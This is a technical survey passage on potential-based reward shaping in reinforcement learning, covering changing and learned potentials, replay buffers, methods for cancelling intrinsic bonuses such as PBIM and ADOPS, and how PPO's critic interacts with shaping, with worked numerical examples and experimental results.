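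Changing potentials also break Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting values, because the starting values are set before the potentials change. An unshaped learner that starts from the original potential then no longer matches the shaped one. If the potential of the next state has risen by 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the shaped learner's update adds an extra 0.9 times the learning rate to the value of the action taken, and nothing extra to the other actions in that state. With a learning rate of 0.5, the extra amount is 0.45, which can be enough to change which action looks best, though the effect is temporary for a single Q-learner.

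With two agents, the effect of changing potentials can last. In a version of the coordination game where the safe path gives a reward of 5, agents without shaping learned to match less than 10% of the time. Random potentials that never converged made them match more often, even when the potentials favoured the state of failing to match, and the agents never settled on that state. Devlin and Kudenko attribute the improvement to the changed exploration, so it came from luck rather than from good guidance in the potentials.

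### What the potential may depend on

If the potential changes, the same move can earn different shaping rewards at different times, so the shaped task is no longer an MDP over the original states. It becomes one again if the state includes whatever determines the potential. The guarantee then concerns policies for this enlarged process, and how useful that is depends on what the designer had to add. Bahrpeyma separates five cases:

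- **The clock.** If the potential follows a schedule fixed in advance, adding the time is enough. A grid of 100 cells with a schedule of 1,000 steps has 100,000 pairs of position and time.
- **A summary that updates itself.** A belief about where a hidden object is, or a set of visit counts, can be added in the same way if its next value depends only on its present value and the newest observation.
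- **The learner's own parameters.** The state now has to include the learner's Q-values or network weights, and possibly its stored experience.
- **The whole history.** If no summary is sufficient, the result can only be about histories.
- **Information from the future.** If a program later recalculates the potential on arrival with data it didn't have at the time, but keeps the old potential on departure, the two no longer match and the theorem doesn't apply.

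The third case matters most in practice and is the easiest to misread. The shaping rewards still cancel along every run, wherever the potentials come from. But the enlarged process includes the learner, and each action changes the weights that determine later potentials. Nobody has shown that this process is stationary in the way convergence proofs require. Bahrpeyma therefore warns against claiming that such a potential preserves the optimal policies of the original MDP. The warning is about what a learner will find, since the cancellation doesn't depend on stationarity.

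Some potentials only appear to change during training. Toro Icarte and colleagues' stage potentials change when the robot picks up coffee, but each pair of position and stage keeps the same value throughout training, so the theorem for fixed potentials applies directly.

### The learner's own values as the potential

The ideal potential is V*, which the learner is trying to find. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the learner's current estimate of it instead. Their potential is

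Φ(s) = η max Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over actions and η, the shape scale, sets the strength of the shaping. Each update goes as follows:

1. Take a transition from s to s′ with task reward r.
2. Compute V(s) and V(s′), the largest current Q-values in the two states.
3. Replace r with r + γηV(s′) − ηV(s).
4. Do the ordinary Q-learning update with this reward.

The new estimate for the action is therefore r − ηV(s) + γ(1 + η)V(s′). This changes one line of existing code and requires no knowledge of the task.

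Adamczyk and colleagues prove that learning converges if η is small enough, even though the learner trains on a reward calculated from its own estimates. Suppose two Q-tables differ by at most D in any entry. After one update of every entry, they differ by at most (|η| + γ|1 + η|)D. If that factor is below 1, repeated updates bring all tables to the same limit. The factor is below 1 when η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), an upper bound of about 0.053 for γ = 0.9 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99.

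In the limit, the potential is η/(1 + η) times V*, and the Q-values are

Q*(s, a) − η/(1 + η) × V*(s)

The theorem as printed leaves out a factor of η in the potential, but the proof includes it. A fixed potential of that size would produce the same result, so the optimal policy is the same, but no fixed potential gives the same updates during training. In the chain, η = 1 would give the same two Q-values at s1 as the fixed potential of 0.5. The values shrink but the gap between them doesn't, so the choice between actions becomes a larger part of what the learner has to represent.

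The upper limit on η is sufficient but not necessary. On a 7-by-7 grid with γ = 0.8, repeated full updates needed about 20% fewer rounds when η was roughly three times the proven maximum. But a large η can also make full updates diverge, as in a task with a single state whose only action leads to the goal with a reward of 1. A full update replaces V with 1 − ηV, so with η = 2 the estimates run 0, 1, −1, 3, −5. With the same η and a learning rate of 0.1, they run 0, 0.1, 0.17 and approach the correct limit of 1/3. For the simplest method of learning state values, Adamczyk and colleagues show that shaping is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the task reward by the same number. A small learning rate can therefore allow a large η.

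They then added the method to DQN and trained it on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps each, with five runs per setting. They tried six positive values of η from 0.5 to 10 and compared the best one for each game with ordinary DQN.

| Change in score with the best η | Games |
| --- | --- |
| More than doubled | 5 |
| Rose by between 10% and 100% | 16 |
| Rose by 10% or less, or stayed the same | 13 |
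| Fell | 6 |

The median score across games, as a percentage of human performance, rose from 45% with ordinary DQN to 60% with shaping. This comparison favours shaping, because ordinary DQN had only one setting, while shaping had six and the best was chosen after seeing the scores, so chance alone would make it look good. Even the best setting did worse than no shaping in six games. Some of the gain may also come from a higher effective learning rate. Comparing shaping with a retuned DQN would show whether it does.

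The best single value of η across all games was about 2. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, that is about 400 times the largest value covered by the convergence theorem. Negative values, which the theorem mostly covers, did worse than η = 10.

Results on continuous control were mixed. Shaping clearly helped across 20 runs per setting in Pendulum, where the learner swings up and balances a rod. The gain in Hopper may be noise, and there was no significant gain in Humanoid.

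### Replaying old experience

DQN and similar algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. According to *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), this lets the learner reuse data and makes the mix of training examples change more slowly. In its Atari experiments, the buffer held 100,000 transitions and the network was updated every four steps, so the oldest transition was about 25,000 updates old. If the potential has changed with every update, the implementer has to choose which version to use for each stored transition.

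Bahrpeyma distinguishes three properties that discussions of this problem tend to run together:

- Correct pairing: the potentials on arrival and departure match, so that the shaping rewards cancel along a run.
- Faithful rewards: each stored transition keeps the shaping reward that the agent actually received.
- A stable target: the values that the network is trying to predict don't drift for reasons unrelated to its own errors.

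A learner can still come to prefer the wrong action when the program's pairing is correct and its rewards are faithful. Suppose two actions in the same state both end the episode. The agent tried the left one when the state's potential was 1 and the right one when it was 3. The task rewards are 0 for left and 1 for right, so the stored shaped rewards are −1 and −2. A network that fits them wrongly prefers left. This happens because the potential shifts the Q-values of all actions equally only at a single moment, while the buffer holds rewards computed at many different moments.

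Recalculating both rewards with the current potential of 3 gives −3 and −2, and the learner again prefers right. This is ordinary potential-based shaping with the latest potential, but it doesn't give a stable target either. If the potential of a next state has just risen by 1, every action leading there gains 0.9 at once. The network's value for that state should fall by 1 to compensate, but until training lowers it, those actions are overvalued. Each revision of the potential repeats this process, so the learning problem keeps changing slightly.

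The worst choice is to recalculate only half of the shaping reward. For example, the departure and arrival states of a transition might have had potentials of 1 and 2 when the agent made it, but have potentials of 3 and 4 now. With γ = 0.9, the original shaping reward is 0.8 and the fully recalculated one is 0.6. Combining the old departure potential with the new arrival potential gives 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6, which is wrong under both the old and the new potentials.

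| Treatment of stored transitions | Correct pairing | Faithful rewards | Stable target | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Store both original potentials | Yes | Yes | No | Old and new shifts mix |
| Recalculate both with the current potential | As for a fixed potential, until the next revision | No | No | The problem keeps changing |
| Recalculate only the arrival | No | No | No | The guarantee is lost |
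| Revise at long intervals and empty the buffer each time | Approximately, within an interval | Approximately, within an interval | Approximately, within an interval | Less reuse of data |
| Limit how fast the potential changes | Exact only if both potentials are stored | Exact only if both potentials are stored | Approximately | Slower correction of bad hints |

Emptying the buffer works only if the potential stays fixed for every network update in the interval. DQN also keeps a target network, a copy that lags behind the main network and supplies the values of next states. If that copy still reflects the previous potential, its values reintroduce the old shift. Algorithms that add up rewards over several steps have a similar problem when one sum includes transitions from before and after a revision.

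Adamczyk and colleagues recalculate both terms whenever they use a transition. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) does the same, according to Bahrpeyma, and relies on Devlin and Kudenko's theorem to keep improving a learned potential throughout training. Strictly, once it has recalculated the stored rewards, the relevant theorem is the one for fixed potentials, which applies only until the potential is next revised.

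Bahrpeyma found no controlled comparison of these options. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) gives some indirect evidence from tasks where the environment changes. Its method chooses stored transitions according to how much the environment had changed, and it performed about 11.5% better than the best existing replay methods on four simulated robot tasks. This supports reweighting old data, but a changed potential affects only a transition's shaping reward, which the program can recalculate, rather than making the whole transition wrong as a changed environment does.

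*Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a failure with potentials whose weights changed after every episode, even though the shaping reward was only about 5% of the task reward. It attributes the failure to a combination of uncancelled shaping terms, outdated rewards in the buffer and weights that changed faster than the agents' value estimates could follow. The shaping reward was too small to have simply overwhelmed the task reward, but its size doesn't show which of these causes was responsible, and each has a different remedy.

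Algorithms such as PPO, which train only on recent data from the current policy, avoid the storage problem, but their learning target still changes whenever the potential does.

### How fast a potential may change

Devlin and Kudenko's theorem allows a potential to change by any amount at every step, as long as it stays bounded and the versions match. It does not specify how fast the potential can change while a learner still keeps up. Bahrpeyma found no general rule for this, even for learners that store values in tables. Designers choose update frequencies, fading rates and the point at which to freeze a potential by trial and error. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation* also lists as an open problem how to bound the error in the learner's targets in terms of how fast the weights drift and how old the stored data are.

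The two-action example suggests what such a bound might look like. If a state's potential changes by at most d per update and the buffer spans n updates, the shifts in two stored rewards can differ by at most dn. The learner will therefore rank two actions correctly if their values differ by more than dn. With 25,000 updates in the buffer and a gap of 0.1 between the actions, d has to stay below 0.000004. Over the roughly 2.5 million updates of a full Atari run, the potential could still move by up to 10. But this bound covers only actions that end the episode. In longer tasks, the errors also pass through the estimated values of later states, and it is unclear how much they would grow.

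A potential that changes more slowly isn't always better. Bahrpeyma suggests calculating a value-based potential from the target network, because it changes more slowly, and updating the potential less often than the network itself. Adamczyk and colleagues also expected the target network to help, but in their experiments it removed the benefit of shaping. Only the potential from the faster-changing main network improved on ordinary DQN. They don't explain the result, but the target network's potential may have lagged too far behind the learner's current value estimates.

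## Making an arbitrary bonus safe

Much of the guidance designers have doesn't come as a potential, fixed or changing. "Turn right here" is advice about an action, and a reward for novelty depends on everything the learner has seen. Small errors add up quickly, so a bonus that is nearly potential-based can still do more than slight harm.

### Almost potential-based

Suppose that on every step the bonus F differs by at most ε from γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is some bounded potential that is zero in terminal states. Over a run, the potential-based part adds up to −Φ(start) for every policy. The discounted differences add up to at most

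ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

in either direction. Apart from the common shift, the bonus can therefore raise a bad policy's return by at most ε/(1 − γ) and lower the best policy's return by at most the same amount. If the bad policy comes out on top, its task return is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below the optimum.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound allows a loss of 2. In a task whose only reward is 1 at the goal, a learner that never reaches the goal would still satisfy it.

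No better general bound exists. Suppose an agent chooses once between two endless jobs, one with a task reward of 0.0199 per step and one with none. A bonus of −0.01 per step for the first job and +0.01 for the second differs from a potential of zero by 0.01. With the bonus, the first job earns 0.0099 per step and the second 0.01, so the agent takes the second and loses 1.99 in discounted task reward. If no run lasts longer than 50 steps, the same ε allows a loss of at most about 0.79.

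An ordinary bonus is rarely this close to a potential-based reward. In the three-state chain from the earlier sections, where γ is 0.9, the plain bonus of 0.5 for entering s1 differs from every potential-based reward by at least 0.215 on some move. The bound on the loss is then 4.3, although no policy in the chain can lose more than 1.

### Turning the bonus into a potential

Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to remove the error by learning a potential that reproduces the bonus. Call the designer's bonus B. Alongside its Q-values, the learner keeps a second table, Φ(s, a), and trains it on the negative of the bonus:

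Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β [ −B(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ]

Here a′ is the action the agent takes next and β is a learning rate. The shaping reward is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where the first term uses the newest value of Φ. Because Φ is learned from −B, this difference equals the bonus B once Φ settles. If B is 1 on every step and γ is 0.99, Φ settles at −100 and the shaping reward on each step is −99 + 100 = 1.

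In a test on the 20 by 20 grid where a plain bonus for moving right or down had trapped the learner in a cycle, the learner improved much faster with the converted bonus than without advice. The converted bonus also did best of five schemes at balancing a pole, where the learner reliably reached the optimal policy after 30 episodes.

As with other look-ahead advice, the learner has to add the potential back when it chooses an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues calculated the amount to add as Φ₀, the potential at the start of training, so there would be nothing to add if the table started at zero.

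Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake. The shaping rewards from time t onwards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), the negative of the potential at that time, and Φ₀ is correct only for the first state and action the agent ever visits. After that, the potential is no longer zero and differs between actions.

Another way to see the failure is that once Φ has settled, the shaping reward equals B on average, so the learner is in effect training on R + B. If adding B directly changes the optimal policy, adding its converted form must change it too. The good result on the grid may have occurred because 100 episodes were too few for the tables to settle.

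Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and an "expert" who rewarded every move away from it. The converted bonus kept the learner from the optimal policy, even when they raised the initial exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.5. The learner reached the optimal policy when they added back the current potential.

But the corrected learner was slower than one without advice, even when the expert was good. Suppose a recommended action's potential was −0.5 when the learner computed its shaping reward, and has since fallen to −0.8. The Q-value still contains +0.5 from the old potential, but the correction now adds −0.8, so the action is valued 0.3 too low. While the potential keeps falling, good advice makes the learner undervalue the recommended action.

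### Letting the advice fade

Behboudian and colleagues' replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The learner trains its Q-values on the task reward only and still learns Φ from the bonus, but uses it only to choose actions. When it acts greedily, it takes the action with the largest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Because Φ is the negative of the advice's value, this favours advised actions. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode. After C episodes, the advice has no influence, and the agent is an ordinary learner with the usual convergence guarantee.

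PIES found the optimal policy on the small grid despite the bad expert. With good advice, it learned faster than plain Sarsa on the large grid and in pole balancing. However, Behboudian and colleagues tuned C to each case, and on the small grid the best values were 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. A designer needs this protection mainly when they don't know whether the advice is good, and choosing C then risks either following bad advice for too long or dropping good advice too soon.

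Marom and Rosman proposed belief reward shaping in 2018. As Bahrpeyma describes it, the designer states prior beliefs about the rewards, and the influence of those beliefs decreases as the learner gathers data. Under suitable conditions, Q-learning still finds the optimal policy of the original task.

In a simple Bayesian average, such a belief fades as observations accumulate. Suppose the designer believes that an action earns 1 and gives this belief the weight of ten observations, but the action actually earns 0. The learner's estimate is 0.5 after ten tries and 0.01 after 990. The belief fades fastest where the agent goes most often, as does the bonus in UCBVI-Shaped, whereas the PIES bonus fades at the same rate everywhere.

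An error of 0.01 can still cause a loss of 2 at γ = 0.99, by the bound above. The learner would need to observe every state and action about 200,000 times to bring the possible loss down to 0.01. That is a worst case, but it shows that advice that has nearly faded can still matter in a long task.

### Bonuses as loans

Intrinsic bonuses are harder to handle because they depend on the learner's own past. A common one, random network distillation (RND), trains a network to imitate a second network with fixed random weights. The bonus is the imitation error, which is larger in unfamiliar states. Intrinsic bonuses can also leave an agent stuck in front of a "noisy TV" that keeps surprising it. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, agents with RND tend to seek out danger, which researchers call "dancing with skulls".

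Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, introduced a method for cancelling such bonuses, which they call PBIM. Let Uₜ be the discounted sum of all bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. The bonus at step t is then

Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁

which is already a difference of potentials, with Φₜ = −Uₜ. The program doesn't need to know U, because it only ever pays out the difference. The one thing missing is that the total must not depend on what the agent does. PBIM therefore pays the bonuses as usual and, on the last of the N steps, replaces the bonus with a charge:

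−( F₀/γ^(N−1) + F₁/γ^(N−2) + … + F_(N−2)/γ )

Each bonus is later subtracted from the reward, after being divided by γ once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 1 on each of three steps, the amount subtracted on the fourth is 1.37 + 1.23 + 1.11, or about 3.72. Discounted to the start, that is 2.71, exactly the discounted total of the three bonuses. The agent therefore cannot gain by making the subtraction happen earlier or later. From any step onwards, new bonuses cancel against their own subtractions. Only the subtraction for earlier bonuses remains, and no later action can change its discounted value.

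PBIM works only if episodes end and the bonus at each step doesn't depend on later actions. Bonuses based on visit counts or RND meet the second condition, but empowerment, which rewards states from which the agent can influence much of what follows, generally doesn't.

If all bonuses are positive, the agent receives steady rewards followed by one large penalty at the end of the episode, and it may learn to avoid the states where episodes end. A normalised version therefore subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the final penalty averages about zero.

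Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, extended this to repayment at any time, which they call generalised reward matching:

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ γ^(i−t) Fᵢ m(t, i)

The sum runs over all steps i up to t, and m(t, i) is the share of the bonus from step i that the program subtracts at step t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and the program may not subtract any part of a bonus before giving it. This family provably contains every shaping reward that can be shown to keep the optimal policy by the telescoping argument.

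The simplest methods in this family cancel each bonus after D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. With D = 0, the bonus is cancelled immediately, and with a very long delay the method becomes PBIM. With D = 1, a state's potential is the bonus the agent received on entering it, divided by γ.

The bonus influences the learner more when the deduction that cancels it comes later. A perfect planner would foresee the deduction and ignore the bonus, so the bonus guides the learner only until the learner discovers that the two cancel out. Forbes and colleagues deliberately delay this discovery, whereas Laud and DeJong wanted informative rewards to arrive as early as possible.

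### Keys and cliffs

Forbes and colleagues tested these methods on a small grid where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with at most 640 steps per episode. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. The bonus is α/n on the n-th visit to a square within an episode, with visits counted separately depending on whether the agent has the key. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, delaying the goal by a step lowers its discounted value by at most 0.005, while the second, third and fourth visits to a square earn about 0.013, 0.008 and 0.006. An agent therefore gains by idling for three steps on every new square. The table shows what PPO learned with these settings.

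| Reward | Training steps until it converged | Steps per episode afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No bonus | never | 635 |
| Plain bonus | 6.1 million | 62 |
| PBIM | never | 635 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.3 million | 51 |
| Delay of 10 steps | 1.2 million | 38 |
| Delay of 10 steps, normalised | 1.2 million | 38 |
| Delay of 1 step | 5.9 million | 36 |
| Delay of 1 step, normalised | 1.7 million | 38 |

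With the plain bonus, the agent learned to solve the task but also to dawdle. Most of the corrected bonuses removed the dawdling and sped up learning, and a delay of ten steps worked well in both versions. A delay of one step gives weaker hints. If two successive bonuses are both 1, the second corrected bonus is 1 − 1/0.995, or about −0.005, so the agent gets a small reward for entering new territory and then a slight penalty for staying there. With γ = 0.99, an agent without a bonus solved the task sooner than one with the normalised one-step version. The figures appear to come from one training run per setting, so small differences between them mean little.

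In a second test, a Q-learner had to walk along a cliff edge to a goal 13 steps away, a task it could learn without a bonus. With plain RND, it took about 4,000 episodes to match the rewards earned after about 500 without a bonus, and it settled on a longer route. With either one-step version, it reached the shortest route in all ten runs. The bonus still somewhat distracted learners using PBIM or the ten-step delay without normalisation after 5,000 episodes, so their behaviour did not yet fully match the theoretical guarantee.

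### Montezuma's Revenge

Both tests had short episodes, whereas Montezuma's Revenge has long ones in which an agent rarely earns any points without an exploration bonus. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the earlier methods on this game, using PPO with RND as the baseline. None of the methods beat the uncorrected bonus.

PBIM failed completely because the amount it subtracts to cancel a bonus grows with the delay. At γ = 0.99, that amount grows by about 1% per step, which is a factor of about 620 over 640 steps and more than 10¹⁹ over the 4,500 steps that an episode of this game can last. After the first such subtractions, the agent stood still on every step and never scored. Shorter delays worked better, but even a one-step delay was significantly worse than plain RND in ten runs, with or without normalisation.

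Forbes and colleagues also tested a variant of PIES that multiplies the RND bonus by a weight that falls to zero by halfway through training. The agent did well at first, then lost performance as the weight approached zero and never recovered, evidently because it still needed the bonus to keep scoring.

### Correcting only the harmful part

Cancelling every bonus removes more than policy invariance requires. Forbes and colleagues give the example of a bonus equal to the task reward. This bonus doubles every reward, so it cannot change the optimal policy. Generalised reward matching would still cancel it, and no potential-based method can reproduce it because its total depends on what the agent does.

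Their alternative, ADOPS, steps in only when a bonus would change a choice. The learner keeps separate estimates for the task reward and for the bonus. Let V and Q be the task values of the current policy in a state and of one action there, and let V_I be the value of future bonuses. The program compares the policy's total with the action's total:

gap = (V + V_I) − (Q + F + γV_I(s′))

It then adds a correction to the bonus:

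- If the action is worse than the policy for the task (Q < V), the correction is min(0, gap − c), where c is a tiny constant such as 10⁻⁷.
- Otherwise, the correction is max(0, gap).

Suppose an agent in a room goes to the exit half of the time, watches a flickering screen a quarter of the time, and opens an empty cupboard the remaining quarter. Its task value is 1.0 and its bonus value is 0.2, so we compare each action's total with 1.2.

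| Action | Task value | Bonuses now and later | Total | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watch the screen | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Open the cupboard | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | none |
| Go to the exit | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | +0.1 |

The cupboard keeps its full bonus because the bonus doesn't make it look better than following the policy. The screen drops to just below 1.2, and the exit rises to 1.2.

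The method works without episodes that end, and the bonus may depend on later actions. But the proof needs accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that settles only on "stable" policies. A policy is unstable if changing one action in one state gives a policy that the learner would prefer under any mixture of the two. Forbes and colleagues consider the stability assumption mild, since any competent learner should find such a small improvement. Because the corrections depend on the current policy, there is no single shaped task whose optimal policies could be compared with those of the original task. The result instead concerns which policies the learner can settle on. The method also leaves an extremely thin margin. In the example, the exit is worth one ten-millionth more than the screen, and a neural network's estimates are nowhere near that precise. The margin doesn't grow when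 the agent starts going to the exit every time, because the program lowers the screen's value only as far as it has to.

Because the estimates were poor early in training, Forbes and colleagues also tried phasing in the correction, with a weight that rises from 0 to 1. Over 20 runs each, every version of ADOPS scored higher than plain RND and all the earlier corrections. They report a statistically significant lead over plain RND only for the phased-in version (p = 0.038), which is modest evidence given the number of comparisons. A version that started with half the usual bonus learned even faster, which suggests that the standard RND weight was too high for this game. Plain RND ran only at that weight, so tuning it better might remove some of the advantage.

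### Potentials over everything the learner has seen

Forbes and colleagues' method takes back the reward for a discovery by the end of the episode, although the learner keeps the information it gained. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) object in *BAMDP Shaping* that information is still valuable after an episode ends, and they instead define the potential over the learner's whole history.

Their framework is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which treats learning itself as a decision problem. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, only how probable each one is. A state in this larger problem consists of the agent's position and every state, action and reward it has seen so far. A policy for the larger problem is therefore a complete learning algorithm, and the best one explores exactly as much as is worthwhile. A shaping reward over histories has the form

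F(hₜ) = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

where hₜ is the history up to step t and φ is its potential.

Their first theorem is that the best algorithm for the shaped problem is guaranteed to be the best for the original one if and only if the shaping reward has this form. The proof uses the telescoping sum, and the converse uses a counterexample like that of Ng, Harada and Russell.

This matters for meta-learning, where an outer program searches for a good learning algorithm. In one test, the learning algorithm had ten pulls on two levers, which paid out with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. Lidayan and colleagues set the potential to the number of pulls on whichever lever had paid out first. The outer program found a good strategy sooner and still converged to the optimal one. When it received the same count as a plain bonus, it produced an algorithm that stuck with the first lever to pay out, even if that was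 the worse one.

The exact theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent ends up with the optimal policy for its particular environment. The best learning algorithm stops exploring once the expected gain is less than the reward lost by exploring, so it may never find that policy.

Lidayan and colleagues' second theorem covers ordinary reinforcement learning with potentials that are bounded and never decrease during training. For any tolerance ε > 0, there is a training step after which every policy that is optimal with shaping has a task return within ε of the best. The shaping rewards telescope over an episode, so the policy affects their sum only through the final potential. Because the potential is bounded and never decreases, it can eventually rise by no more than ε, which limits the advantage it can give a bad policy to ε.

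For example, suppose an agent has 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the potential is the number of different levers it has tried. Once it has tried them all, the potential stays constant. In 32 runs, DQN tried more levers with this potential than without it and still settled on the right one. By contrast, a bonus for varied behaviour kept the agent switching between the right lever and the others.

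The theorem doesn't give a time by which this happens, and an agent that hasn't pulled the hundredth lever after a million steps would still get a bonus for pulling it. The argument also seems to fit episodes of fixed length best. If the agent can end an episode early, discounting shrinks the leftover potential less in short episodes than in long ones, and Grześ's condition on terminal states matters again.

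Lidayan and colleagues then trained PPO on Mountain Car, where the car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With a plain bonus for distance from the lowest point, the car learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. An ordinary potential based on the same distance was safe but didn't help, possibly because the car lost reward each time it rolled back down. Using the greatest distance so far, slightly smoothed, as the potential did help. Rolling back doesn't reduce the greatest distance, so the car could gather momentum without losing the bonus it had already received.

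Curiosity bonuses don't fit this form directly, because prediction errors rise and fall. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting them into two potentials. The first is an ordinary potential that rewards visits to unfamiliar states, computed from a predictor that stays fixed during each episode. The second records the learning model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples. A noisy TV cannot keep raising that accuracy, so the agent soon stops earning a bonus for watching it.

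### What each route costs

| Route | What has to hold | What happens to the guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept a small error | Every step is within ε of a potential-based reward | It stays, at a possible loss of 2ε/(1 − γ) |
| Learned potential, with the current value added back | The potential is bounded, and zero where episodes end | Good advice can slow learning |
| PIES | The weight reaches zero with enough training time left | It disappears on a fixed date |
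| Belief reward shaping | The learner tries everything often enough | It fades where the learner has data |
| PBIM and reward matching | Episodes end, and bonuses don't depend on later actions | It lasts until the learner foresees the charge |
| ADOPS | Value estimates are accurate, and the learner settles on a stable policy | Only the part that would change a choice disappears |
| Rising potential over the history | The potential has a ceiling and never falls | It ends when the potential stops rising |

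A designer who may have to stop training early has a reason to prefer PBIM or reward matching in tasks with short episodes. Like ordinary potential-based shaping, these methods preserve the ranking of half-trained policies as well as the optimum. The guarantees of PIES, belief reward shaping, ADOPS and rising potentials apply only to the end of training. In Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS was the only tested correction to beat the plain bonus, but its lead was modest and its guarantee depends on accurate value estimates, which the learner lacked early in training.

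## Fixed potentials in deep reinforcement learning

A neural network's imprecise value estimates caused some of the trouble in Montezuma's Revenge, and they also cause trouble with an ordinary fixed potential. In a network, unlike a table, an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. The network improves by small adjustments to its current behaviour, so it can get stuck at a policy that never collects the data needed to find a better one. The theorem about potentials establishes which policies are best, but guaranteeing that training finds one requires a separate result, such as Watkins and Dayan's for tables.

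### How PPO learns

Most of the experiments here use PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. PPO trains a policy, which gives the probability of each action, and a critic, which estimates the value V of each state under that policy. The program runs the policy for a fixed number of steps, often far fewer than an episode. It then estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. The usual estimate starts from the critic's error at a single step,

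δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and adds later errors with decreasing weights until the window ends:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the sum covers roughly the next 17 steps.

PPO makes actions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, reusing each batch several times. To keep the policy from changing too much, it removes the incentive to make either change larger than about 20% of the action's old probability. If an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.20, raising it above 0.24 brings no further gain on that batch. On seven simulated robot tasks, this limit raised the average score from −0.39 to 0.82, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1.

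### When the critic cancels the potential

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), which introduced the formula for Â, points out that δ is a shaped reward with the critic's estimate V as the potential. PPO therefore already shapes its rewards, and it sums them with the smaller discount factor γλ. HuRL also combines shaping with a smaller discount factor, but uses a heuristic as the potential instead of the critic's estimate.

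Suppose the designer adds their own potential Φ. Shaping lowers the correct value of each state by Φ(s), so a fully adapted critic outputs V − Φ. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that the error δ is then exactly the same as without shaping. For example, if V rises from 0.60 to 0.62 in one step while Φ rises from −0.5 to −0.4, with no task reward, δ is the same with or without shaping.

| | Reward | Critic before | Critic after | δ |
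| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shaping | 0 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.0138 |
| Shaping, critic has adapted | 0.104 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.0138 |
| Shaping, critic still at zero | 0.104 | 0 | 0 | 0.104 |

Shaping affects the policy only until the critic has adjusted to the shaped rewards. This is the network version of Wiewiora's equivalence, since a program without shaping would make the same updates if it added Φ to its critic's output.

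The potential can also cancel when the critic is wrong. If λ = 1 and the window reaches the end of the episode, the shaping rewards in Â add up to −Φ(sₜ), which is the same for every action in that state, so shaping acts only as a baseline. For smaller λ and an unchanged critic, a long window leaves this as well:

γ(1 − λ) [Φ(sₜ₊₁) + γλΦ(sₜ₊₂) + (γλ)²Φ(sₜ₊₃) + …]

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the next state's potential has a weight of only 0.05, while those of all later states have a combined weight of 0.78. With λ = 0, the next state's potential would have a weight of 0.99. The hint still reaches PPO when λ = 0.95, but it is spread over many steps.

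This may partly explain why PPO gained nothing reliable from using the exact optimal values as the potential in the trading experiment from *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*. With that potential, each action's expected reward is minus a multiple of its squared distance from the best action, which is about as informative as a reward can be. But the experiment used λ = 0.99 and no discounting, so each action's advantage also included the effects of roughly a hundred later actions. A much smaller λ would have been the natural choice with that potential.

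The critic was also a weak point, because a critic can estimate well which states are good and still be useless for choosing between similar actions. Without shaping, it accounted for about 93% of the variation in returns. The researchers then took 120 states and compared two actions on either side of the policy's choice. The critic's ranking of the two actions matched simulated returns in 51.7% of cases, which is close to chance.

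### What a single step pays

The shaping rewards of an episode add up to a fixed number, but until the critic has adapted, PPO reacts to their timing. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the reward for an ordinary step into two parts:

F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term measures progress, and the remaining per-step term depends only on where the agent is. Many designers use minus the distance to the goal as the potential, which makes the per-step term positive and largest far from the goal.

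Suppose the potential is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal, with γ = 0.99. An agent that stands still at the start, or bumps into a wall there, gets a shaping reward of 0.01 per step. Without discounting, this adds up to 3.24 over 324 steps, while a 20-step walk to the goal earns only about 1.1 in shaping. With discounting, standing still earns 0.96, and the walk earns 1 plus the task reward. A learner that evaluates behavior over short windows may take a while to learn that the walk is better.

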